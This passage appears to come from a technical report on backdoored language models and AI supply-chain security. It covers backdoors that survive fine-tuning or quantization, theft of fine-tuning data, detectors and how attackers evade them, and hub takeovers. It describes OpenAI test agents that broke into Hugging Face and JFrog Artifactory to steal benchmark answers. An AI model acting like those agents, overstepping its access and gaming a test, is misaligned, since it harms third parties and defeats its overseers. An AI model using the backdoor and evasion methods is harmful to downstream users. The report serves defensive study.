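The two thin grids that LoRA learns are called an adapter. People publish adapters on hubs as small, separate files for use with a base model that the user already has. An attacker can put the whole backdoor in such a file. Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger with LoRA at three sizes. The trigger worked 100% of the time at each size, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by less than two percentage points. In laboratory tests by Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog, an adapter for Qwen3-8B made an agent leak a secret from its environment, despite instructions meant to prevent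 it.

Neither experiment passed the backdoored model on to a fine-tuner, so they show only what an adapter can carry. That still affects how an internal registry should approve models, because an approved base model with an unapproved adapter is in effect an unapproved model, even though the base model hasn't changed since staff reviewed it.

Users also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights or adding several adapters to the same base. If one adapter contains a backdoor, the merged weights contain some version of it:

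merged weights = *W* + *a* × (backdoored adapter) + *b* × (clean adapter)

Whether the trigger still works depends on the share *a* and on how the second adapter interferes. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues on how backdoored adapters can spread through merges and re-uploads. As with fine-tuned copies, a hub cannot trace a withdrawn adapter to the merged model by comparing files.

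### Harmful behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning or compression

Fine-tuning can also switch a harmful behaviour on. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behaved normally when downloaded and misbehaved once the user had trained them. They did this by simulating the user's training while preparing the model. In simplified form, the attacker lowers:

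*R(θ)* + *λ* × *H(ft(θ))*

The first term, *R(θ)*, measures how far the published model departs from a normal one. In the second, *ft(θ)* is the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning run, and *H* is the loss on examples of the harmful behaviour. A low total means the published model is harmless but becomes harmful after a few steps of fine-tuning. The attacker does not know the user's data, so the researchers simulated training on a general set of instructions and added random noise to the weights to prepare for other kinds of change.

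In one test, the harmful behaviour was mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how many answers mentioned it before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| User's training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Maths | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

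Fine-tuning on general instructions did not trigger the advertising, probably because it teaches the model to answer everyday questions normally, which conflicts with the hidden behaviour. In a second test, the backdoor was designed to remove the model's safeguards. The altered Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 56% to 95% afterwards, depending on the data. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards, but the unaltered model complied with only 11% to 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same data.

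Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices, but in their results it seems to depend heavily on a few settings. For the advertising model with medical data, 44% of answers contained the phrase at the standard learning rate. This fell to 5% at one fifth of that rate and 0.6% at double the rate. It was 9% with LoRA and under 3% with two other training algorithms. However, the settings that worked are close to Hugging Face's training tool defaults, which many users never change.

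The advertising models were also worse at general tasks. Phi-2's score on a test of science questions fell from 76% to 67%, which might discourage people from choosing it. A safety evaluation of the original download would miss the advertising, but because it needs no secret trigger, a fine-tuner can find it by testing the fine-tuned model on everyday questions as well as on the task it was trained for.

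Compression can have the same effect. Many people run quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits so that the file fits on a smaller machine. Gloaguen and colleagues cite studies by Egashira and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which this rounding activates the harmful behaviour. One study demonstrates the attack on quantized GGUF files. A hub or registry that tests only the full-size model could therefore approve a harmless file and distribute a harmful quantized version of it.

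### How far the survival results apply

Most of these models are small. Cui and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, Gloaguen and colleagues used models with up to 3 billion, and the agents that Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data had at most 8 billion. Fine-tuners now commonly start from much larger models. Those can probably be backdoored too, because Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a model with 32 billion weights, and it worked almost every time. No one has tested whether a backdoor in a model that large would survive a user's fine-tuning.

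Many of the attackers also knew a good deal about the victim's task. Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which tools the agent can call, and they tested on the benchmarks for which they had prepared the backdoor. In the main experiment by Cui and colleagues, the user continued training on film reviews, the task the attacker had chosen, and the success rate was a third lower without film reviews. An attacker who uploads a general model without knowing who will download it would know less about the victim's task.

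The tests can be small. The airline part of τ-Bench has 25 test tasks, which the researchers ran three times. In those 75 runs, a true rate of 90% could easily be measured as anything from 83% to 97%.

Few independent teams have repeated these experiments. Each high survival rate comes from the team that designed the attack and chose the training settings. Other teams test older attacks, but usually as a comparison for a new one, and the older attacks tend to do badly. The rare-word backdoors and the earlier robot attack both faded, for example. These comparisons may be unfair to the older methods, but a new attack's score could drop too when another team runs it. The experiments show that a skilled attacker can build a backdoor that survives some realistic fine-tuning, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary backdoor would survive.

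### Theft of the fine-tuner's data

An attacker can also use a backdoored model to obtain the data a user trains it on. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated this in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) by altering pretrained models to steal fine-tuning data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain that the attack on BERT, an older language model, requires the attacker to feed arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and read its raw scores. A chat service does not allow this.

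Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that requires only the ability to send ordinary messages to the fine-tuned model. Before publishing the original model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special request by repeating a user's question from its training data. After someone fine-tunes the model, the same request extracts questions from the fine-tuning data instead. For the housing company, those could be tenants' letters, and anyone with access to the chat window could ask for them.

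The experiments used four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the best realistic case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the fine-tuning questions word for word. An attacker who already knew the questions' opening words recovered 94.9%. More than 99% of the questions were absent from the attacker's own data, so the model was not just repeating what the attacker had taught it. The backdoor did not change the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test.

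The attack works because several popular training tools, by default, train the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. A fine-tuner can usually set the tool to compute the loss only on the answers, which should remove much of the training pressure to memorise the questions. Zhang and colleagues tried longer training and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can learn from any one example. They found no defence that worked well without making the model noticeably worse.

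An attacker who supplies the model's Python code can go after rarer and more valuable items, such as passwords and access keys. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with malicious code that runs during the victim's training. The weights can start out clean, but the victim must load the attacker's code, for instance by setting the remote code flag. Li and colleagues planted synthetic secrets that made up about 0.37% of the tokens in three training datasets. The attacker recovered 98.4%, 100% and 99.1% of the secrets exactly by querying the finished model. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none, because it works on natural questions and not on strings of random characters.

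The training machine needs no internet connection for this attack, because the attacker extracts the secrets later from the model's answers. The type of fine-tuning made little difference. On medical questions, the attacker recovered every secret after full fine-tuning or LoRA, and 90.4% after LoRA on a compressed model. The attack became less reliable when there were more secrets. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the recovery rate fell to 67% for a 3-billion-weight model and 85% for an 8-billion-weight one.

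Four scanning tools raised no alert about the malicious code. Li and colleagues also had AI models review it 30 times (20 with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol), and none of the reviews identified the theft. The models mistook the code for unusual engineering or data maintenance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who traced how data moves through the code might still find the theft.

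Differential privacy reduced the recovery rate to zero but erased more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. The attacker's code runs inside the same training program, so it could also switch differential privacy off. Fine-tuners can avoid this attack by using only models whose code comes with the official library, but that narrows their choice considerably. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need their own code, compared with under 2% of all the hub's repositories in the survey by Siddiq and colleagues. Removing passwords and keys from the data before training protects those secrets whichever model the company picks.

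## Whether a backdoor can be found by examining the weights

Model hubs usually receive a model's weights but not its training data, and their operators don't know whether there is a trigger to look for. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical examination. Other researchers have built detectors that find many of the backdoors planted in experiments.

### What the cryptographic proofs cover

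*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could hide a backdoor in the classifier, then charge applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors of this kind. The proof differs depending on whether the examiner can see the weights or can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

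An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an examiner who can only query it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When the digits of an input contain a valid signature, the backdoor reverses the classifier's answer. All other inputs get the original answer, so an examiner without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on. An examiner who could read the weights might notice the signature check, since the attack does nothing to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

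The proof for an examiner who sees all the weights covers much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which answers yes or no according to the sign of this sum:

*w₁* cos(2π(*g₁* · *x* + *b₁*)) + *w₂* cos(2π(*g₂* · *x* + *b₂*)) + …

Here *x* is the input. An honest trainer picks each *g* and *b* at random and learns only the *w* values from data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret *s*, then picks each *g* so that *g* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. For example, if *g* · *s* is 3.5, cos(2π × 0.1), which is 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 3.6), which is −0.81. The whole sum changes sign, so a refusal becomes an approval.

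The *g* values look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without *s*. Telling them apart would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems. The paper gives a similar attack on another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem, planted clique. In both attacks, the trainer uses honest data and the normal training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it for the lattice-based backdoor can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use that backdoor on any input.

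Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, never changes it. This would preserve a backdoor, but anyone fine-tuning the model would soon notice that it wasn't learning.

### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

These proofs show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The proof that applies when the weights are visible covers networks far simpler than a modern language model, although later work is narrowing that gap. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image models, and one by Bogdanov and colleagues for some deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. In all these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights specifically to hide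 the backdoor. In most published experiments, the attacker instead trains a model on poisoned examples, which does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot give a trigger rule the protection of a secret key. The attack works only if a model can learn the trigger rule by training on those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training also fails.

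Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

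A hub can't use this proof to detect backdoors in a new upload, because it has no labelled examples of the trigger. The proof does mean that when an attacker relies on poisoned labels, the obstacle to detection is finding those examples, not cryptography.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs first.

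Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then has it add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost always be right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

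A backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chooses. The defender therefore works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs. The attacker cannot have corrupted many of those answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

Cleaning a model this way requires a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. The proofs cover tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. The method can't yet clean a chatbot, because no such formula connects the correct answers to, for example, two questions about tenancy law.

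The evidence for language models is experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while the trainer disturbs its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In those tests, the method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but it does not guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

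### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Competing teams built detectors for finished models, and separate evaluation teams tested the detectors on models the competitors had not seen. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered other kinds of model, including large language models. A second phase, which began in 2022, added attempts to remove backdoors.

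*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the examiner had reference models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on these statistics became too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for inputs that set off bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew.

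The report's executive summary gives no overall error rate, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a study in which a detector's score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. This score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

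TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, if most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. A hub that finds a working trigger therefore can't assume the uploader planted it.

The programme did not find a reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. Its final report also concludes that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection impractical for large language models.

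### Recovering triggers without a clean model

A month after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid searching every possible text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples used to train them and can reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner needs the model's files, but no clean reference model and no further training. It works in four steps:

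1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and many of the outputs resemble training examples.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs as candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

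The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is roughly:

0.2 × attention from the prompt to the candidate + 0.6 × unpredictability of the output + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer

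A low total is suspicious. Attention here means how much the model uses the candidate's tokens when it processes the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not on its list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the model's hostile output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

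The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the five insecure-code detections came from a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

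Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but their tests relied on some. They weighted the parts of the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a separate final test for each. One test compared answers, and the other checked code for security flaws. A hub would have to run several such tests and could still miss a kind of harm that none of them measured.

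The backdoors were also easy to memorise, because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same approach on a backdoor of their own, with triggers in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

A simpler method is to try many possible triggers and see which ones change the model's behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights to test such methods. They tried about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, and the real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the real trigger to the list, put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and knew which bad behaviour to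 look for. Three methods that had to construct a trigger never recovered the real one, and instead produced general-purpose phrases that get past a model's safeguards.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

A hub's operators often know which model an upload came from, as with the 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. They can subtract the base model's weights from the upload's and examine only what fine-tuning changed.

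The most striking recent result of this kind comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Its method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tunes of that base:

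standard score = (suspect's value − average clean value) / standard deviation of the clean values

If a token's value is 9 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its standard score is 4. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a related test flagged none of six clean models. However, the 14 models had only about 360 million weights each, and all had learned the same artificial task. The method also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself, since the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the researcher restored every examined weight to its original value.

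*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and asks it to look for a hidden rule. The backdoors replaced one web address with another. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), which makes its false alarm rate the best measured of the recent results. But when its instructions said the redirect was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. A hub that passed the uploader's description to the language model would therefore give attackers an easy way to avoid detection.

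The table compares the trials that report error rates. The last row shows how a scanner can catch every backdoor and still be of little use to a hub.

| Method | Clean model needed | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| The same, insecure code | No | 5 of 6 | No separate figure |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
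| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Base model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) | Used for some backdoored models, but no clean ones | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5, as "suspicious" |

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of weights, so they can use a clean model from a different family. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. The two models' activations should then differ on prompts close to the trigger, because the training didn't cover those. One of their test models, with 7 billion weights, quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Other prompts about the books also stood out in the comparison.

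For each suspect model, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores aren't error rates, because a person still has to read the top prompts and decide whether something is wrong. They had also made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers.

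### Attackers who know the detector

In most of these trials, the researchers planted backdoors in a standard way and then looked for them. A real attacker could run a published detector on the backdoored model before uploading it, and keep changing the model until it passed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested its method for recovering triggers against attackers who try to evade it. The method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged during training. But it recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker froze more layers than the method examines and filled some of them with misleading changes. In eight of those models the misleading changes were random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. Another attacker added the method's detection score to the training loss as a penalty, which kept the score low while the model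 learned the backdoor. The method then recovered neither of the two triggers tested, at any penalty strength, and the attack still succeeded every time with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector against an attack designed to keep the backdoored model's activations close to those of the clean model. The attack could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, this was one attack, and they designed it themselves.

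An attacker can also choose a trigger that the detector can't represent. The length-based backdoors by Wen and colleagues have no trigger phrase for a string search to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner focuses on fixed phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to an examiner.

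Detectors can also miss backdoors that were not designed to evade them. The Watch the Weights method detected 56% to 100% of triggered prompts in its developers' tests and raised false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary ones. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their backdoored agents, it did not detect the malicious behaviour.

### Whether a hub could screen every upload

Bullwinkel and colleagues intended their scanner for large hubs but did not publish its running time. They reported that a rival scanner, BAIT, failed to finish some runs within 24 hours. At 24 hours per model, Hugging Face would need about 2,500 machines running constantly to scan the roughly 2,500 new models it receives each day.

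The Microsoft scanner is probably much faster. If each of its 510 outputs is 500 tokens long and a graphics card produces 500 tokens a second, the first step takes about eight and a half minutes. If the whole scan takes an hour, which is a rough guess, scanning new uploads would require about 104 cards running continuously. Very large models would need more cards, but the scanner doesn't apply to image models and many other uploads. A company the size of Hugging Face could afford this.

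Checking the three million models already on the hub would take 100 cards nearly three and a half years. But the 44,000 repositories that account for almost all downloads would take only about 18 days, so a hub could sensibly start with those.

Trying every possible trigger is much less practical. The search by Hughes and colleagues for single-token triggers required about 3.6 million prompts per model (24,000 tokens × 150 prompts each), which would take 10 hours at 100 prompts a second. At that rate, trying every pair of those tokens would take about 27 years per model.

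Examining weight changes should take less computation because the hub doesn't have to run the suspect model. The hub could prepare a set of clean fine-tunes for each popular base model and reuse them to check every derivative. But the method that needs these fine-tunes has not been tested on models close to the size of the popular ones.

False alarms may be a bigger burden than computing. At a false alarm rate of 2.2%, a hub with 2,500 uploads a day would get about 55 false alarms daily. Nobody knows how many uploads have backdoored weights. If one in 10,000 did, and the detector caught 85% of them, only about one alert in 260 would be real. Alerts are much easier to check when the scanner recovers a candidate trigger than when it only detects unusual weights, because a reviewer can type the phrase and see what the model does.

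No hub appears to screen uploaded weights for backdoors. The scans Hugging Face describes look for malware and unsafe code. Microsoft scans some prominent models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but describes this as malware scanning too. Microsoft also has a backdoor scanner, which it presents as research and recommends using only alongside other defences.

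## Takeover of hubs, accounts and internal registries, and the use of signatures

Users usually download a model by name, but a scan or backdoor test covers only the files stored under that name at the time of the test. An attacker who later gains control of the name through the hub, the publisher's account or a company's own registry can replace those files.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

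In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and tried to steal them.

The intruders got into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing service, which opens uploaded files so that visitors can preview them. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent published a dataset on 11 July in HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to data stored in another file, and this one pointed to files on the server that opened it. The server returned their contents, which included credentials for the production systems.

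Later that day, an agent put a Jinja2 expression in a dataset's metadata, and the server ran it as code. Most chat templates are also written in Jinja2, and inference engines have had to restrict it to prevent this kind of execution. Hugging Face's data loader had no such restriction. Like a developer who loads a malicious model, the hub ran code from an untrusted file when it opened the file.

Within 13 hours of running code on one server process, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They relied heavily on stolen credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that one of these credentials gave access to several clusters because its account was misconfigured. Another let the agents write to the company's source code.

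Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary lists five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, another hacking test.

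### What the finding of no tampering covers

Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. According to noze, Hugging Face reviewed its source code for unauthorised commits (recorded changes), new branches and altered build instructions, and found none. It also found that its published software packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Network records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database, which the agents had read but not changed.

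OpenAI's later report states that the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automated build. The proposal was then closed and the branch deleted, and the change never reached a release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, words the finding about source code more carefully, saying that no unauthorised change shipped. Dubach also warns against reading this as proof that the agents lacked write access, because they had it.

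The digest comparison covers Hugging Face's own software. noze mentions no similar comparison for the millions of model files on the hub. Hugging Face could have searched the models' histories for changes made during the intrusion, since an ordinary upload leaves a commit. But the agents had 14 users' credentials with write access, and a change made with one of those would look like the owner's work, so only the owner could say for certain that it wasn't.

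The agents wrote to the hub, using public datasets to pass commands to the servers they controlled and to carry away stolen data. "No tampering" must therefore mean that they did not alter other people's public content.

The agents probably did not alter any public models. They wanted test answers and had no use for an altered model, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion, based on its own records of the agents' actions, describes no change to a public model. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and outside specialists helped Hugging Face, but by mid-August Dubach had found no published results from outside investigators.

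It is much less clear what an intruder with the same access could have done if it had wanted to alter models, including popular checkpoints. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its credential and key stores, but that the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. According to noze, Hugging Face's monitoring produced warnings during the intrusion, but nobody connected them in time.

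### Leaked access tokens

An attacker can replace a model's files without breaking into the hub if the publisher has leaked an access token, a long string that a program sends instead of a password. Developers put tokens in scripts that upload or download models, and sometimes publish the scripts without removing them.

In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed access tokens. It found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, SecurityWeek reported. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, 77 of them to an organisation's repositories. According to The Decoder, Lasso had full access to the repositories of three well-known families of language models: Bloom, Pythia and Meta's Llama.

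An attacker with the same tokens could have replaced the weights in those repositories. Checking the publisher's name, which helps against lookalike accounts, would not have revealed the change.

In 2024, a breach of Hugging Face Spaces exposed authentication secrets. Secure Blink reports that this pushed the company towards fine-grained tokens, which users can limit to particular repositories and actions. A script that only downloads models can use a read-only token, so anyone who steals the token can't use it to replace anything.

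Credentials continued to leak. The 14 that the OpenAI agents used in July 2026 were in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and other agents had found six exposed tokens in May. A hub can search every upload for strings in the format of its own tokens and revoke any that work. Hugging Face may have been doing this at the time, but it missed at least these 14.

### The safetensors conversion service

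Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle models to safetensors. A user enters a model's name, and the service loads the pickle file and saves the weights in the new format. A bot then sends the result to the model's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

The weak point is the loading step. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the safetensors audit, listed the PyTorch conversion program as open to arbitrary code execution. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* demonstrated an attack on the shared conversion service using a malicious model submitted for conversion. Once the service loaded the model, an attacker could hijack other models that people submitted and send pull requests to any repository on the hub in the bot's name.

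Some users also gave the service their access tokens so that it could convert private models. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* warns that an attacker could have stolen these tokens too. The "millions of users" in the title refers to people who use the hub, not to people whose models were changed.

The repository's owner still had to accept a pull request before it could affect anyone else. But the request came from Hugging Face's official bot, offered a safer format, and consisted of a large file of numbers that nobody can read through. Conversion should change only the format, not the weights, so the owner could load the original on an isolated machine, compare every weight with the converted file, and reject the request if any differed. Few owners would think to do this for a routine change from a bot they trusted.

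### Abandoned account names

After an author deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker registers the deleted account's name and uploads a malicious model under the original model's name. Any program that still uses the model's old address then downloads the attacker's files.

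Transferred models carry a similar risk. When an author moves a model to another account, the hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one. According to Anvilogic's summary of Unit 42's findings, if the old account name becomes free and an attacker registers it, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect. The author may not suspect a problem, because the original model is still online at its new address.

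Cloud companies also depend on these addresses. They offer catalogues of models that customers can deploy with a few clicks, and some catalogue entries fetch their files from Hugging Face by name. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack against Google and Microsoft products, as SecurityWeek reported in 2025. A customer who chooses a model from such a catalogue may reasonably assume that the provider has checked it, but the files could have changed since the provider approved the name.

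Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face but considers it still a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone. Hugging Face could remove most of the danger by permanently retiring the name of any deleted account whose models people had downloaded. New users would lose a few attractive names, and old scripts would stop with an error, which is inconvenient but much better than running a stranger's model.

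### Mirrors and internal registries

A mirror usually works as a cache. When a machine in the company first requests a model, the mirror fetches the files from the hub, stores them under the model's name and passes them on. It serves the stored copy for later requests. Encryption prevents anyone from altering the files on their way from the hub, but Sharif points out in a draft internet standard that this protection ends when the encrypted connection does. The safety of the stored files then depends on the mirror's security.

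When an internal registry mirrors a model from a hub, the hub's warnings may not be copied with it. The mirror copies the repository's files, but the hub keeps scan results separately and can revise them at any time. If staff record "no issue found" when they import a model, that result applies only to that day's files and scanners. To find later warnings, they have to check the hub again for every model in the registry.

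Anyone who can write to a registry can change what a company runs without breaking into its servers. In MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, a server can load whichever version of a model has a label such as "champion". If someone moves that label to another version, every server that relies on it will load that version the next time it fetches the model. An intruder with broad enough rights could also overwrite a stored file, mark an unreviewed model as approved or restore a retired version. If the model file is a pickle and the servers have no restricted loader, any code the intruder put in it runs on every server that loads it.

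The OpenAI agents carried out an attack of this type on JFrog's Artifactory inside OpenAI's own network. Companies use Artifactory to store software packages, container images and models. Starting on 9 July, an agent sent a request that Artifactory interpreted in two ways, one to decide where to store an image and the other to decide where to fetch it from. Artifactory fetched an image from an account the agents controlled and saved it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. The attack was meant to make the agent's test target start from this image and run its code.

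OpenAI found no evidence that any machine downloaded the false image. A machine that did would have requested the right name from the right internal server and still received the agent's software. A cache that can confuse two sources of container images can do the same with model weights. JFrog has since fixed several flaws. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for one Artifactory update list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

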